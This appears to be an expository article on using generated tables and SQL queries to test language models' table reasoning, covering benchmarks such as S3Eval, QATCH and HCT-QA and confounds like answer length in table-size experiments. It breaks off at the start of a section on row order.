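# Synthetic Tables and Queries as Tests of Language-Model Reasoning

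## Tables, queries and the reasons for generating them

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now give these models spreadsheets, reports and database extracts as well as prose. To test how well a model handles tables, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They can collect real tables and pay people to write the questions and answers, or they can write a generator, which is a program that fills a table with random values, writes a question about it in SQL (the standard language for database queries) and runs that query on ordinary database software to get the correct answer. A benchmark is a set of questions on which researchers compare models, and a synthetic benchmark is one made by a generator.

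### A small table and six operations

A table arranges data in rows and columns. In the table below, named `sales`, each row records one city's sales of one item in one year. Each column holds one kind of fact, which is named in the header at the top. A cell is the single value where a row meets a column.

| city | item | year | units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | lamp | 2021 | 40 |
| Lyon | chair | 2022 | 15 |
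| Oslo | lamp | 2021 | 25 |
| Oslo | chair | 2021 | 20 |
| Quito | lamp | 2022 | 60 |

A database usually holds several tables. Suppose this one also has a table named `places`, which pairs each city with its country (Lyon with France, Oslo with Norway, Quito with Ecuador). Six SQL operations matter most for what follows.

| Operation | What it does | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Picks the columns to return. | `SELECT city FROM sales` | Lyon, Lyon, Oslo, Oslo, Quito |
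| WHERE | Keeps only the rows that meet a condition. | `SELECT units FROM sales WHERE item = 'lamp'` | 40, 25, 60 |
| GROUP BY | Puts rows with the same value together, so that a function can work on each group. | `SELECT city, SUM(units) FROM sales GROUP BY city` | Lyon 55, Oslo 45, Quito 60 |
| HAVING | Keeps only the groups that meet a condition. | the query above, with `HAVING SUM(units) > 50` at the end | Lyon 55, Quito 60 |
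| ORDER BY | Sorts the result. | `SELECT city, units FROM sales ORDER BY units DESC LIMIT 1` | Quito 60 |
| JOIN | Matches rows from two tables that share a value. | `SELECT country, units FROM sales JOIN places ON sales.city = places.city WHERE item = 'chair'` | France 15, Norway 20 |

`SUM` is an aggregate function, which turns many numbers into one. The other common ones are `COUNT`, `MIN`, `MAX` and `AVG` (the average). In the ORDER BY example, `DESC` puts the largest value first and `LIMIT 1` keeps only the top row.

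Database software does not work through a query in the order in which a person writes it. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *S3Eval*, give the fixed sequence: FROM, ON, JOIN, WHERE, GROUP BY, HAVING, SELECT, ORDER BY, LIMIT. The difference matters as soon as a query has several parts. Take this one:

`SELECT city FROM sales WHERE year = 2021 GROUP BY city HAVING SUM(units) > 40`

WHERE runs first and leaves three rows, one for Lyon and two for Oslo. GROUP BY then makes two groups, with sums of 40 and 45. HAVING drops Lyon, because 40 is not greater than 40, and SELECT returns only Oslo. A reader who forgets the WHERE step gets all three cities, and one who reads "greater than" as "at least" gets two. A one-line query thus has several possible sources of error, which a researcher can add or remove.

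### Three tasks on the same table

Researchers can turn a question such as "Which cities sold more than 40 items in 2021?" into a test of a language model in three ways.

In the SQL execution task, the model gets the table and the query above as text and must state the result without using database software. In text-to-SQL, the model gets the question in English and the names of the tables and columns, and must write the query, which software then runs. In table question answering, the model gets the table and the English question and must answer "Oslo".

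The answer is the same in all three tasks, but the work is different. In text-to-SQL, the model has to match "sold" to the column `units`, but it does not have to add 25 and 20. In SQL execution, it has to do the addition, but the query already names the column. In table question answering, the model has to do both, unless it writes a query and a database runs it. Researchers do not always separate the tasks, and some count text-to-SQL as a method of table question answering.

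Some experimental evidence supports a difference between answering questions from a table and translating them into SQL. In *TAPEX*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) took BART, a general language model, and trained it further on SQL queries and their results. This raised its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, a collection of English questions about Wikipedia tables, from 38.0% to 57.5%, but gave it no significant advantage in text-to-SQL. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their training data did not teach the model which words in a question refer to which columns, and a model can learn to translate "total" into `SUM` without learning to add. This result comes from one model, far smaller than those in use today, so it does not settle how the abilities relate in current systems. But it shows that a gain in one task need not carry over to another, so a claim about "reasoning over tables" should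 name the task tested.

### What is wrong with collected tests

Researchers began generating tables and questions because tests collected from real ones have four persistent defects, even though real tables are what people care about.

One reason is to avoid leakage, since a model that met a test question during training can answer it from memory. This problem affected text-to-SQL research before large language models existed. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes older collections in which each SQL query came with four to ten paraphrases of the same English question. The usual split put some paraphrases in the training set and others in the test set, so a system only had to recognise which stored query to reuse. When other researchers split the data so that no query appeared in both sets, the scores of all the leading systems fell steeply. Yu and colleagues also tested systems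 on databases absent from training. The best system produced a matching query for 12.4% of the questions, whereas systems had scored above 80% on some of the older collections. Spider's queries were also harder, so the gap does not measure memorisation alone.

Lei and colleagues also worry that benchmarks for large language models tend to use well-studied tasks whose data are probably in the training text. A newly generated table of random values cannot have been in that text, but very similar tables and queries can, and contamination studies must account for this.

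Another motive is to save labour. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours on Spider's 10,181 questions, or roughly six minutes per question. *HCT-QA* (Ahmad, Naeem and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from PDF tables with nested headers and subtotals, took around 1,170 hours for 1,880 tables and 9,835 questions. A language model wrote two thirds of those questions in half an hour, but people then needed 600 hours to check its output. They marked 24% of the model's questions as ambiguous and 4% as nonsense, and nearly half of its answers needed minor corrections.

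The same team also wrote a generator, which took several hundred hours to develop. Setting up a new family of tables takes them about an hour, and after that each table with a question takes less than a second. The development time averages less than a minute for each of the 67,747 questions produced, but a team that needs only a few hundred questions might do better to write them by hand.

Very long inputs pose a problem besides expense. Lei and colleagues point out that some models accept texts of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a person can reliably read and assess in a reasonable time.

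The reference answers that researchers use to mark a model can also be wrong. Ahmad and colleagues inspected 206 randomly chosen items from HiTab, a benchmark of tables with hierarchical headers. They judged 22% of the reference answers wrong and 8% of the questions unrelated to their table. They also found minor grammatical errors in 37% of the items and typing errors in 12%. With a sample of this size, chance could move the 22% by about six points either way, and the inspectors were building a rival benchmark. Even an error rate of about 16% would be bad. A model that answered every question correctly would lose about a fifth of the marks, and a model that repeated the annotators' mistakes would score higher.

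Text-to-SQL benchmarks also contain annotation errors. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had SQL experts review two of the most widely used benchmarks with the help of a checking program. They found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that have public reference queries. In one example, the question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query reads a column that also counts kindergarten. Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions as errors, so the percentages do not mean that more than half of the reference answers are wrong.

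Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set and re-ran 16 systems on it. Some systems moved by as many as nine places in the ranking, and one rose from seventh to first as its score increased from 62% to 81%. The ranking on the corrected questions correlated only weakly with the ranking on the uncorrected ones. The sample is small, but a leaderboard whose order can change this much is a poor guide to which system is better.

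In the SQL execution task, a generator removes this source of error almost entirely, because database software computes the answer and nobody has to translate between a question and a query. Generators that also produce English questions bring back some of the risk, because each question has to mean exactly the same thing as its query.

The last defect, and the most important for experiments, is that a researcher cannot vary a found collection at will. Suppose the researcher wants to learn whether long tables are harder than short ones. In a collection from the web, the long tables might be sports results and the short ones election summaries, with different columns and different kinds of question. If a model does worse on the long tables, the cause may be the number of rows or the subject. The number of rows is the factor, the property under study, and the subject is a confound, a second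 property that changes along with it. A generator can hold the columns and the query fixed and change only the number of rows.

*LTEM* (2026), which proposes a new way of writing tables as text, uses generated tables to control their complexity. A finding that one text format beats another may hold only for tables within a certain range of complexity, and existing benchmarks, assembled for other purposes, do not control complexity systematically. The *LTEM* set has 1,089 tables and 4,356 questions, spread over six defined levels of structural complexity, with the subject of each table drawn independently of its level.

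Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *SynthCorp*, that models quickly score so high on fixed benchmarks that the tests no longer separate them, and that developers cannot aim such benchmarks at a particular ability. Their generator is larger than the earlier ones and simulates a business over time. For instance, a coffee shop starts to record milk choices on its third day, and the simulation produces an old table without that column, a new table with gaps in it and a memo announcing the change. A language model does part of the generating, so the answers, unlike a query's result, are not guaranteed to be correct. Zhang and colleagues check them against a hidden log of every operation in the simulation.

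### From bAbI to S3Eval

Generated tests of reading are older than large language models. In 2015, Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook released the bAbI tasks, which they described in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* as prerequisites for understanding text. A program simulates characters who walk between rooms and pick things up, much as in an old text adventure game. It turns their actions into short sentences and asks questions about the state of the simulated world, and the simulation supplies the correct answers. In one example, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, then takes some milk and an apple. The question is how many objects he is holding, and the answer is two.

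There are twenty such tasks, each testing a single skill as far as possible. Weston and colleagues compare the counting and listing tasks to basic database searches, and the question about Daniel is equivalent to a `COUNT` with a `WHERE` clause. *Dyna-bAbI* (2021) notes that each original task came from a hard-coded script with no convenient way to set the difficulty, and supplies a version that researchers can configure.

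Weston and colleagues thought that a system that failed a bAbI task would probably fail at real problems that need the same kind of reasoning, but that a system that passed all the tasks "is not necessarily close to full reasoning". They also wanted evidence that any method that did well on bAbI also worked on real data.

SQL was first used in this line of work as training material. For *TAPEX*, Liu and colleagues took about 1,500 real Wikipedia tables and a set of templates, which are queries with blanks for column names and values. A program filled the blanks at random from a table, ran each query on a database and discarded those that returned nothing. This produced up to five million pairs of query and result. After training on them, the model gave the correct result for 89.6% of nearly 20,000 new queries over tables it had not seen. Liu and colleagues argued that a model able to execute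 SQL faithfully "should have a deep understanding of tables", and the gain on WikiTableQuestions gives this claim some support. Their experiment also shows that a model can learn to execute queries through practice alone, which complicates the later use of execution as a test.

Two years later Lei and colleagues did use it as a test. *S3Eval* borrows the execution task from *TAPEX* but replaces the Wikipedia tables with random ones. The column names are random English nouns, so a typical query looks for the smallest value of `skeptic`. Lei and colleagues present a model's accuracy on this task as a stand-in for its performance on realistic reasoning tasks in general, a much broader claim than that of Liu and colleagues, which concerned only tables.

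To interpret scores on such a test, a reader needs to know why they differ between conditions and how the model reached its answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right on tables of ten rows and 50% on tables of a hundred. The drop may come from the number of rows, which the researcher meant to vary, or from something that changed along with it, such as the length of the correct answer. Even if the number of rows explains the drop, the 80% may reflect reasoning through the steps of each query, extensive training on queries of the same form, or a shortcut that the generator accidentally left open.

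## How a generator builds a table, a query and an answer

Which of these explanations holds depends partly on how the program makes its questions. S3Eval is a convenient generator to examine because Lei and colleagues published its code and settings. Besides making the table, the query and the answer, the program has to write the text that the model reads and grade the model's reply, and the choices made at each step affect the score.

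### The table

The researcher sets the number of rows and columns, and the program gives each column a type and a random noun as its header. A TEXT column holds random strings of 5 to 12 letters, an INT column holds whole numbers from 1 to 1000, and a DATE column holds dates in year-month-day form. One sample table has the columns `ercilla`, `shucks`, `liter`, `taenia` and `dorado`, and its first row reads 68, 12, `gcrdvo`, `qoath`, `katfuw`. General knowledge doesn't help a model answer questions about this table, because no fact about the world connects `gcrdvo` with 68.

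Purely random values would make a poor test of GROUP BY. If every value in the grouping column is different, each group contains one row and its sum is the value in one cell. S3Eval therefore lets the user set the probability that a value repeats within a column. In the default settings in Lei and colleagues' code, this probability is zero for most columns and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the rest. One of their 15-row sample tables has a column, `huggins`, with only three different strings, and the sample queries group by that column.

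### The query

S3Eval can build queries from two kinds of template. A fine template fixes the whole form of the query and leaves blanks only for column names and values, as in `select <text_col1> from my_table where <int_col1> = <int_1>`. The Easy setting uses only fine templates. A coarse template leaves blanks for whole clauses, which the program fills using a grammar, a set of rules for building valid clauses from smaller parts. The eight coarse templates range from a bare SELECT to a query that combines WHERE, GROUP BY, HAVING and ORDER BY. The General setting also allows queries nested up to three levels deep. All the published templates read from a single table, so S3Eval does not test JOIN.

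With a fine-grained template, the researcher knows exactly which steps each question requires, but the questions are all alike. A grammar gives more variety, but the researcher then needs other ways to control the output, and S3Eval has many of them.

| Part | Setting | Default or options |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Number of rows | 15 to 40 |
| Table | Number of columns | 5 to 8 |
| Table | Mix of column types | 55% text, 35% integer, 10% date |
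| Table | Probability of repeated values, column by column | 0 to 0.5 |
| Table | Length of strings and range of integers | 5 to 12 letters; 1 to 1000 |
| Query | Keywords allowed | SELECT, WHERE, GROUP BY, HAVING, ORDER BY |
| Query | Functions and comparisons | COUNT, MAX, MIN, SUM, AVG; >, <, =, IN (matches any value in a list), LIKE (matches a pattern) |
| Query | Levels of nesting | 1 |
| Query | Length of the query | off |
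| Query | Share of the table's columns and rows that the query uses | off |
| Query | Number of calculations and number of filters | off |
| Answer | Position in the table | off |
| Answer | Number of cells | 1 |

A property that is "off" varies with the random draws rather than staying constant. If a researcher changes only the number of rows and leaves everything else at its default, the number of filters and the position of the answer can still differ from question to question.

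The name of a setting is not enough to repeat an experiment either. Lei and colleagues' main text describes tables of 15 rows and 8 columns for the experiments that use General, but their appendix lists General with 30 rows and 5 columns. The number of questions per table matters too. The example command in the code asks for 1,000 questions with 50 on each table, so it uses only 20 tables. An unusually easy table would affect 50 questions at once, so the 1,000 questions give less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

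### One query, clause by clause

The following table, `goods`, is small enough to work through by hand.

| item | shelf | stock | price |
|---|---|---|---|
| qorv | A | 12 | 40 |
| mefu | B | 7 | 15 |
| tilda | A | 3 | 22 |
| zanek | C | 7 | 9 |
| piro | B | 20 | 31 |

The query asks for the total stock on each shelf, counting only items priced over 10, keeping only totals over 14, and putting the largest first:

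`SELECT shelf, SUM(stock) FROM goods WHERE price > 10 GROUP BY shelf HAVING SUM(stock) > 14 ORDER BY SUM(stock) DESC`

| Order of execution | Clause | Place in the written query | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FROM goods | 2 | Loads the table. | all five rows |
| 2 | WHERE price > 10 | 3 | Drops zanek, which costs 9. | qorv, mefu, tilda, piro |
| 3 | GROUP BY shelf | 4 | Sorts the rows into shelves. | A: 12 and 3; B: 7 and 20 |
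| 4 | HAVING SUM(stock) > 14 | 5 | Compares 15 and 27 with 14. | both groups |
| 5 | SELECT shelf, SUM(stock) | 1 | Returns the two columns. | A 15; B 27 |
| 6 | ORDER BY SUM(stock) DESC | 6 | Puts the largest total first. | B 27; A 15 |

Only SELECT is out of place, so anyone who works from left to right meets `SUM(stock)` before knowing which rows to add up.

The example has a flaw that a random generator can easily produce. Without the WHERE clause, shelf C would have a total of 7, and HAVING would remove it anyway. Without HAVING, the answer would be the same because WHERE has already removed shelf C. A model that ignored only one of the conditions would still answer correctly, and only a model that ignored both would get it wrong.

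### From the database's answer to the model's mark

For most queries, the database can return only one answer, but the sample prompts that Lei and colleagues print contain exceptions. One query averages a column for each value of `huggins` and returns the average for the group with the fewest rows. Two groups pass the filters, with averages of 146.5 and 205, and they tie at four rows each. The reference answer is 146.5, but 205 is equally correct.

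The question that the model itself has to answer in that prompt is worse. It groups the rows by `huggins` and asks for the value of another column, `wear`. The one remaining group has four rows, with the values 272, 219, 3 and 4, and nothing in the query determines which of them to return. Many database systems reject such a query. SQLite, the small database engine for which the S3Eval code prepares its tables, accepts it and takes the value from one of the rows. A solved example in the prompt has the same defect and takes its answer from the first matching row, which gives the model a hint, but about how SQLite behaves rather than about the table.

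The Easy setting has no grouping or sorting, so ties and ungrouped columns cannot occur there. GPT-4 scored 99.4% on Easy and 63.1% on General. Most of that gap surely comes from General's harder questions, but an unknown part may come from questions with more than one right answer. Anyone who generates queries with GROUP BY or LIMIT can avoid this problem by discarding those with ties or ungrouped columns before testing.

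Next, the program writes the table out as text, a step called serialisation. S3Eval offers several formats. In Markdown, the first row of `goods` becomes `| qorv | A | 12 | 40 |`. In S3Eval's "flatten" format, it becomes "row 1 : item is qorv. shelf is A. stock is 12. price is 40." The flattened form repeats every header in every row, so the same table takes up more tokens. A researcher who wants inputs of a given length must therefore specify both the format and the model's tokeniser.

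The prompt tells the model to act as an SQL executor and give only the result. By default, it includes five solved queries on the same table before the real one. Lei and colleagues also wrote a version for models that handle SQL badly, in which the program translates each query into English instructions (filter these rows, then group them, and so on). Scores depend on the prompt as well as the model. When the solved examples also showed the intermediate steps, ChatGPT's score rose from 38.0% to 48.5%.

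S3Eval marks by exact match, so a reply must match the whole reference answer to count. For the query on `goods`, the reply "A 15, B 27" would score zero, although every total is right. By default, S3Eval avoids most such cases by keeping only queries whose answer is a single cell. It would discard the `goods` query but accept a version that returns only the shelf and ends in `LIMIT 1`, for which the answer is B.

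### The scores on S3Eval-Standard

Lei and colleagues generated a fixed test set, S3Eval-Standard, from all their templates and operations as a common benchmark for other researchers. Its inputs range from 2,000 to 40,000 tokens. GPT-4 answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5-Turbo 27.0%. The best of the ten models with downloadable weights, Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 23.2%.

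GPT-4 scored 68.4% on inputs shorter than 4,000 tokens and 43.0% on longer ones. Part of this drop may be because the longest tables exceeded the 32,768-token limit of the version tested. The LLaMA-2 models, which accept only 4,096 tokens, scored between 4.4% and 8.8% on the longer inputs.

These results date from 2023 and early 2024, and Lei and colleagues presented them at a conference in June 2024. There seems to be no published run of S3Eval-Standard on later models. The set was hard for models that are now several generations old, but these scores can't be used to predict how a current model would do.

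### Who makes which part

In S3Eval, a program generates the table and the query, and a database produces the answer. *QATCH* (Papicchio, Papotti and Cagliero, 2025) generates queries and questions over tables that the user already has. Ahmad and colleagues generate tables with nested headers for HCT-QA. In the Synthetic Table Benchmark, the test set in *LTEM*, language models write the cells, questions and answers. In some other generators, including *OmniSQL* (2025), a model writes the SQL and a database engine runs it.

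| Generator | Contents of the table | Query | English question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3Eval (Lei and colleagues) | random values | program, from templates or a grammar | none | database |
| QATCH (Papicchio and colleagues) | the user's own data | program, from templates | program, from matching templates | database |
| HCT-QA generator (Ahmad and colleagues) | program, from a hand-written vocabulary | program, from 15 templates | program, from hand-written templates | database |
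| Synthetic Table Benchmark (*LTEM*) | language models | none | language model | language model, with two others as a check |
| Model-written SQL (for example *OmniSQL*) | varies | language model | language model | database |

**QATCH.** QATCH builds a test from a user's own table, because a company choosing a model for its own data cannot learn much from a test on Wikipedia tables. It fills a set of query templates with the table's column names and values, and fills a matching English template for each query. The queries fall into ten categories, including sorting, grouping, joins and missing values. The answers are exact because a database computes them, and the test data have the same oddities as the user's data.

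The templates for HAVING avoid the kind of flaw in the `goods` query by using the mean of the groups' values as the threshold instead of a random number. On `goods`, the total stock is 15 for shelf A, 27 for B and 7 for C, with a mean of 16.3. QATCH would therefore generate a query for the shelves with a total of at least 16.3, and the answer is B. Unless all the totals are equal, at least one group passes and at least one fails, so a model that ignores the condition gets the wrong answer.

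S3Eval fills every cell, but real tables have gaps. QATCH tests how models handle these gaps with questions about how many rows lack a value. Every model that Papicchio and colleagues tested failed these questions. The text-to-SQL systems mostly wrote queries that searched the column for the word "null".

Papicchio and colleagues also replaced exact match with five measures. Cell precision is the share of the returned values that belong in the answer, and cell recall is the share of the answer's values that the model returned. Tuple constraint is the share of complete rows that are right, tuple cardinality compares the number of rows, and tuple order compares their sequence. On the `goods` query, the reply "A 15, B 27" would score perfectly on everything except tuple order. The reply "B 15, A 27" would have perfect cell precision and recall, since all four values belong in the answer, but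 a tuple constraint of zero, since neither row is right. GPT-3.5 often made this second kind of error, which a measure based only on individual values would not detect.

Papicchio and colleagues' main finding is that scores drop on unfamiliar tables. When GPT-3.5 answered generated questions directly from the small tables in Spider, it averaged 0.79 over the five measures. On generated questions over eight tables from the data-sharing site Kaggle, used as a stand-in for private company data, it averaged between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on the subject area. They conclude that public benchmarks overstate performance on a company's own data. But the Kaggle tables were also far larger, with a median of 5,283 rows against 12 in Spider, and had more numerical columns. Sampling rows and columns to fit the models' limits reduces the difference in size but may not remove it. It is therefore unclear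 how much of the drop in scores comes from unfamiliarity.

Papicchio and colleagues also held the tables constant and changed only the questions. On the same Spider tables, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.78 on the generated questions and 0.65 on Spider's own, probably because template English is plainer. The older text-to-SQL system ResdSQL did worse on the generated questions, scoring 0.88 against 0.96 on Spider's own, and they suspect its training is the reason. Whether template questions are easier or harder than human ones therefore depends on what a model was trained on.

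The HCT-QA generator, written by Ahmad and colleagues, makes two versions of each table because SQL cannot directly query a table with nested headers and subtotals. It first fills a flat table, in which one row might record the value of milk imports in 2022. It then rearranges the data so that this value appears under the nested headers "Import" and "2022", in the milk row of the dairy block. The generator runs the query on the flat table and gives the model the nested one, and the answer is the same for both.

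People write the parts that a random process would get wrong. They write a vocabulary for each of seven subject areas and mark which values depend on others, so that Boston never appears as a city in California. They also write an English version of each of the 15 query templates for every area, because a literal translation of SQL ("for Airlines equals 'Other Airlines'") sounds unnatural. The program requires every value in the main number column to be different, so no two cells there can tie, though two sums could still be equal.

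The generator can reproduce 15 of the 19 layout features that Ahmad and colleagues identified in real documents. It leaves out headers nested to unequal depths, rows that serve only as group titles, and header cells split diagonally. These are the most irregular features, so the generated tables are tidier than the real ones even when their headers look complicated.

In the Synthetic Table Benchmark, rules set only the table's structure. A program chooses a level of complexity, a subject, the numbers of rows and columns, and which cells to merge. Two of Anthropic's Claude models then fill in suitable headers and values, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writes a question, an answer and a list of the cells it used. The tables look much more natural than S3Eval's, but there is no query or database to produce an exact answer.

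As a check, two small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Phi-4-mini, answered every question, and the benchmark keeps only those on which both agreed with GPT-5-mini. *LTEM* acknowledges that all three may share an error. The filter also favours questions that small models can answer, so it removes hard questions along with faulty ones.

The benchmark's own results raise doubts about how well the check works. Every question was included because Phi-4-mini had once given the reference answer, but when *LTEM* later tested Phi-4-mini on tables from the finished set, the model got only 54% of the questions right. Much of the gap may be due to a change in format, since the checking prompt listed each cell with its coordinates and the later test used a new text format. Some of the original agreement may also have been luck.

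Five much larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 81% by a form of exact match that ignores superficial differences. They scored about 95% on comparisons but only 53% on aggregation questions, which ask for a sum or an average. Many of the failures are probably differences in rounding or units, since three smaller models had agreed on the aggregation answers. A more lenient measure, which extracts the numbers from the answers and allows a small tolerance, also gave 94% overall. When a database supplies the answer, a researcher can state the rounding rule in advance.

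**Model-written SQL.** When a language model writes the query and a database runs it, the answer is always right for that query, and the model can invent queries that no one thought to put in a template. But the database cannot check whether the query matches its English question.

Some projects have another model do this check. In *Beyond SELECT* (2025), GPT-4o graded 2,000 items from a synthetic set and 2,000 from Spider, and it rated the synthetic items higher on most criteria, although their SQL was less efficient. OmniSQL reports a rating of 0.883 for the correctness of its synthetic SQL, compared with 0.774 for the human-written queries in BIRD. The gap is believable, given how many errors Jin and Zhu found in BIRD. But a rating of 0.883 leaves room for many flawed items, and a model that grades another model's work may miss the errors that the other model tends to make.

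A stricter filter leaves fewer questions. *Business Logic-Driven Text-to-SQL Data Synthesis for Business Intelligence* (2026) used only the questions that a model judge had given perfect marks, about 110 in all. GPT-5 answered 81% of them correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 62% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55%. With so few questions, the gap between Gemini and Claude could easily be due to chance. The judge may also have rejected unusual questions because it misread them.

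Even when the query and answer are correct, a test can miss a system's mistake, because the table is only one random draw. *SynSQL* (2026) uses language models to write database contents that suit a given question, and tests each text-to-SQL system on several different databases. Every system scored lower than it had on a single database, and the ranking sometimes changed. In the `goods` table, for example, a query that omitted the condition on price would still return B 27 and A 15. If the stock of zanek were 16 instead of 7, the correct answer would stay the same, but the faulty query would also return C 16 between the other two rows.

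## Changing one property of the table at a time

An experiment on generated tables of 15, 50 and 150 rows has one factor, the number of rows, with three levels (the values the researcher gives it). The generator draws column names and values without regard to the number of rows, so any link between size and subject is due to chance and tends to shrink as the sample grows. Sorting real tables by size is a much weaker test, because a table's subject changes along with its size and confounds the comparison. Matching the tables on subject would not fully fix this, since large tables also differ from small ones in ways that nobody has identified.

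Some properties of a table and its queries increase together because of how tables work, even when the generator draws tables at random. A table with more rows is a longer text. A filter that keeps one row in five returns more rows from a longer table, and a sum over those rows has more terms. Generating more tables does not separate these properties, so the researcher has to separate them by design.

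A factorial design is often the best tool for this. The researcher varies two or more factors and tests every combination of their levels. For example, two table lengths and two kinds of query make four combinations, or cells. Every question counts toward both the comparison of lengths and the comparison of query types, and the researcher can also see whether extra length lowers accuracy equally for both kinds of query.

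### A longer table can mean a longer answer

Lei and colleagues report that S3Eval tables with 15 rows and 8 columns have an average input of 1,200 tokens, or about 80 tokens a row. Suppose a researcher lengthens such a table to 150 rows, so that the input grows to 12,000 tokens, and asks for one column of the rows that pass a filter. If the filter keeps one row in five, the correct answer grows from 3 cells to 30.

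Now suppose that the extra length does not affect the model, and that it gets each cell right 99% of the time, independently of the others. Under exact match, the answer counts only if every cell is right, so the expected score is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of cells.

| Rows | Input tokens | Cells in the answer | Exact match at 99% per cell | Exact match at 95% per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
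| 15 | 1,200 | 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 50 | 4,000 | 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 150 | 12,000 | 30 | 74% | 21% |

The score falls from 97% to 74%, although the model handles each cell of the long table exactly as well as each cell of the short one. A researcher who attributed the drop to table length would therefore be wrong about the cause, even though the score does fall as the table gets longer.

The assumption that errors are independent matters because a model that misunderstands the filter gets many cells wrong in the same answer. When errors cluster this way, the same number of wrong cells makes fewer answers wrong. If 99% of cells are right, the exact-match score on 30-cell answers can be anywhere from 70% to 99%, depending on how much the errors cluster.

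The simplest way to keep answers from getting longer as the table grows is to ask only questions whose answer is a single cell, which is S3Eval's default. The researcher can also plant the same number of matching rows, say three, in every table, or ask for a count or a sum, which is one number for a table of any size. Reporting the share of correct cells next to the exact-match score also helps.

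Lengthening a table changes the number of matching rows, their share of the table, or both, because the number of matching rows equals the total number of rows times that share. When a table grows from 15 rows to 150, keeping three matching rows lowers their share from 20% to 2%, so the model has to find rarer rows. Keeping the share at 20% and asking for a sum still gives a one-number answer, but the model has to add 30 values instead of 3. Running both versions helps separate these effects. If the score falls only when the number of matching rows grows, the model has trouble with the amount of arithmetic or writing. If it falls just as far when that number stays at three, the model has trouble searching the longer table.

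### S3Eval's length experiment

Lei and colleagues tested the effect of table length in their Easy setting, where each query returns one column for the rows in which another column equals a given value. Using one simple form of query was sensible because accuracy depends heavily on the operation (ChatGPT scored 79.6% on filtering questions and 24.8% on ones that need sorting). They fixed the number of columns and added rows until the tables reached about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, with 500 questions at each length.

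| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 | 97.2% | 96.8% | 91.8% | 85.2% |
| ChatGPT | 96.8% | 95.2% | 80.3% | 68.7% |
| Yarn-LLaMA-2 (13 billion parameters) | 76.3% | 57.0% | 40.6% | 25.1% |
| LongChat (13 billion parameters) | 48.6% | 39.0% | 26.3% | 19.5% |

All of these models date from 2023. With 500 questions, ChatGPT's drop from 96.8% to 95.2% could easily be chance, but its drop to 80.3% is too large for that. Yarn-LLaMA-2 nominally accepts 128,000 tokens but scored only 12.0% at 80,000, so a model's stated input limit is a poor guide to how much input it can use.

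If these runs kept the default of one cell per answer, the arithmetic above plays no part in the decline, but table length could still matter in two other ways. The largest tables nearly fill the 16,000-token limit of the ChatGPT version tested, which could cause failures unrelated to finding a value. Longer tables also contain more rows that the model might wrongly choose, and a table of 200 rows has eight times as many candidates as one of 25. The experiment can't separate the effect of longer text from the effect of more candidates.

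### An airline agent and the first K rows

A much newer experiment let the answer grow with the table. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, studied a commercial assistant that finds flights people can book with loyalty points. A search returns a table of flights, which the user then narrows with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version, the model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) receives the whole table as text and writes out the rows that remain. In the other, the model does not receive the table. It only translates the request into filter settings, and ordinary software applies the filter and displays the rows.

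In one experiment, Hoang varied the size of the table by choosing different travel dates. On the route from Frankfurt to Bangkok, the version that wrote out the rows was right 92% of the time on results of 9 rows, 0% on 74 rows and 8% on 194. But changing the date also changes the airlines, prices and departure times, so this comes close to sorting existing tables by size.

Hoang therefore ran a stricter test. For each of six routes, he took one table of 112 to 198 rows and delivered only its first K rows, with K between 5 and 100. The request for afternoon departures stayed the same. He ran each route three times at each value of K, for 18 runs per value. The version that bypassed the model was right in every run, while the version that wrote out the rows did steadily worse as K grew (second column below).

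| K (rows delivered) | Correct runs | Rows in the answer, if 42% match | Expected score at 93.5% per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 of 18 (83%) | 2 | 87% |
| 10 | 13 of 18 (72%) | 4 | 75% |
| 25 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 10 or 11 | 49% |
| 50 | 7 of 18 (39%) | 21 | 24% |
| 100 | 1 of 18 (6%) | 42 | 6% |

Hoang concludes that table size alone produces the decline, but the experiment controls only the content and not the length of the answer. On the Bangkok route at K = 100, the correct answer has 42 rows, and the three runs returned 20, 30 and 34 rows. Any answer with the wrong number of rows scores zero.

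The last two columns apply the earlier arithmetic, assuming that the share of matching rows is 42% for every route and every K, and that the model gets each row right 93.5% of the time regardless of table size. The 93.5% was chosen to fit the last line, but it also fits the other lines closely enough that, with 18 runs each, the remaining differences could be chance. So a model that reads long tables as accurately, row by row, as short ones could have produced this curve.

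This does not prove that answer length is the whole explanation. The 42% is known for only one route, and the model often stopped writing too early, so its errors were not independent. Asking for the single cheapest afternoon flight at every K would have kept the answer at one row and shown whether length was the whole explanation.

The confound hardly affects Hoang's practical advice, because an engineer who has to show customers long tables should not have a model retype them, whether the model fails at reading the rows or at writing them. The confound does matter to anyone who wants to cite the 6% as evidence about reasoning over large tables. The other version's perfect score shows that the model understood the request, but it isn't evidence about such reasoning either, because the model never sees the table in that version.

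### Where the relevant rows sit

Changing the order of rows isolates a single property better than changing their number. If a question does not mention row order, a researcher can shuffle the rows while keeping the same cells, answer and input length (give or take a few tokens).

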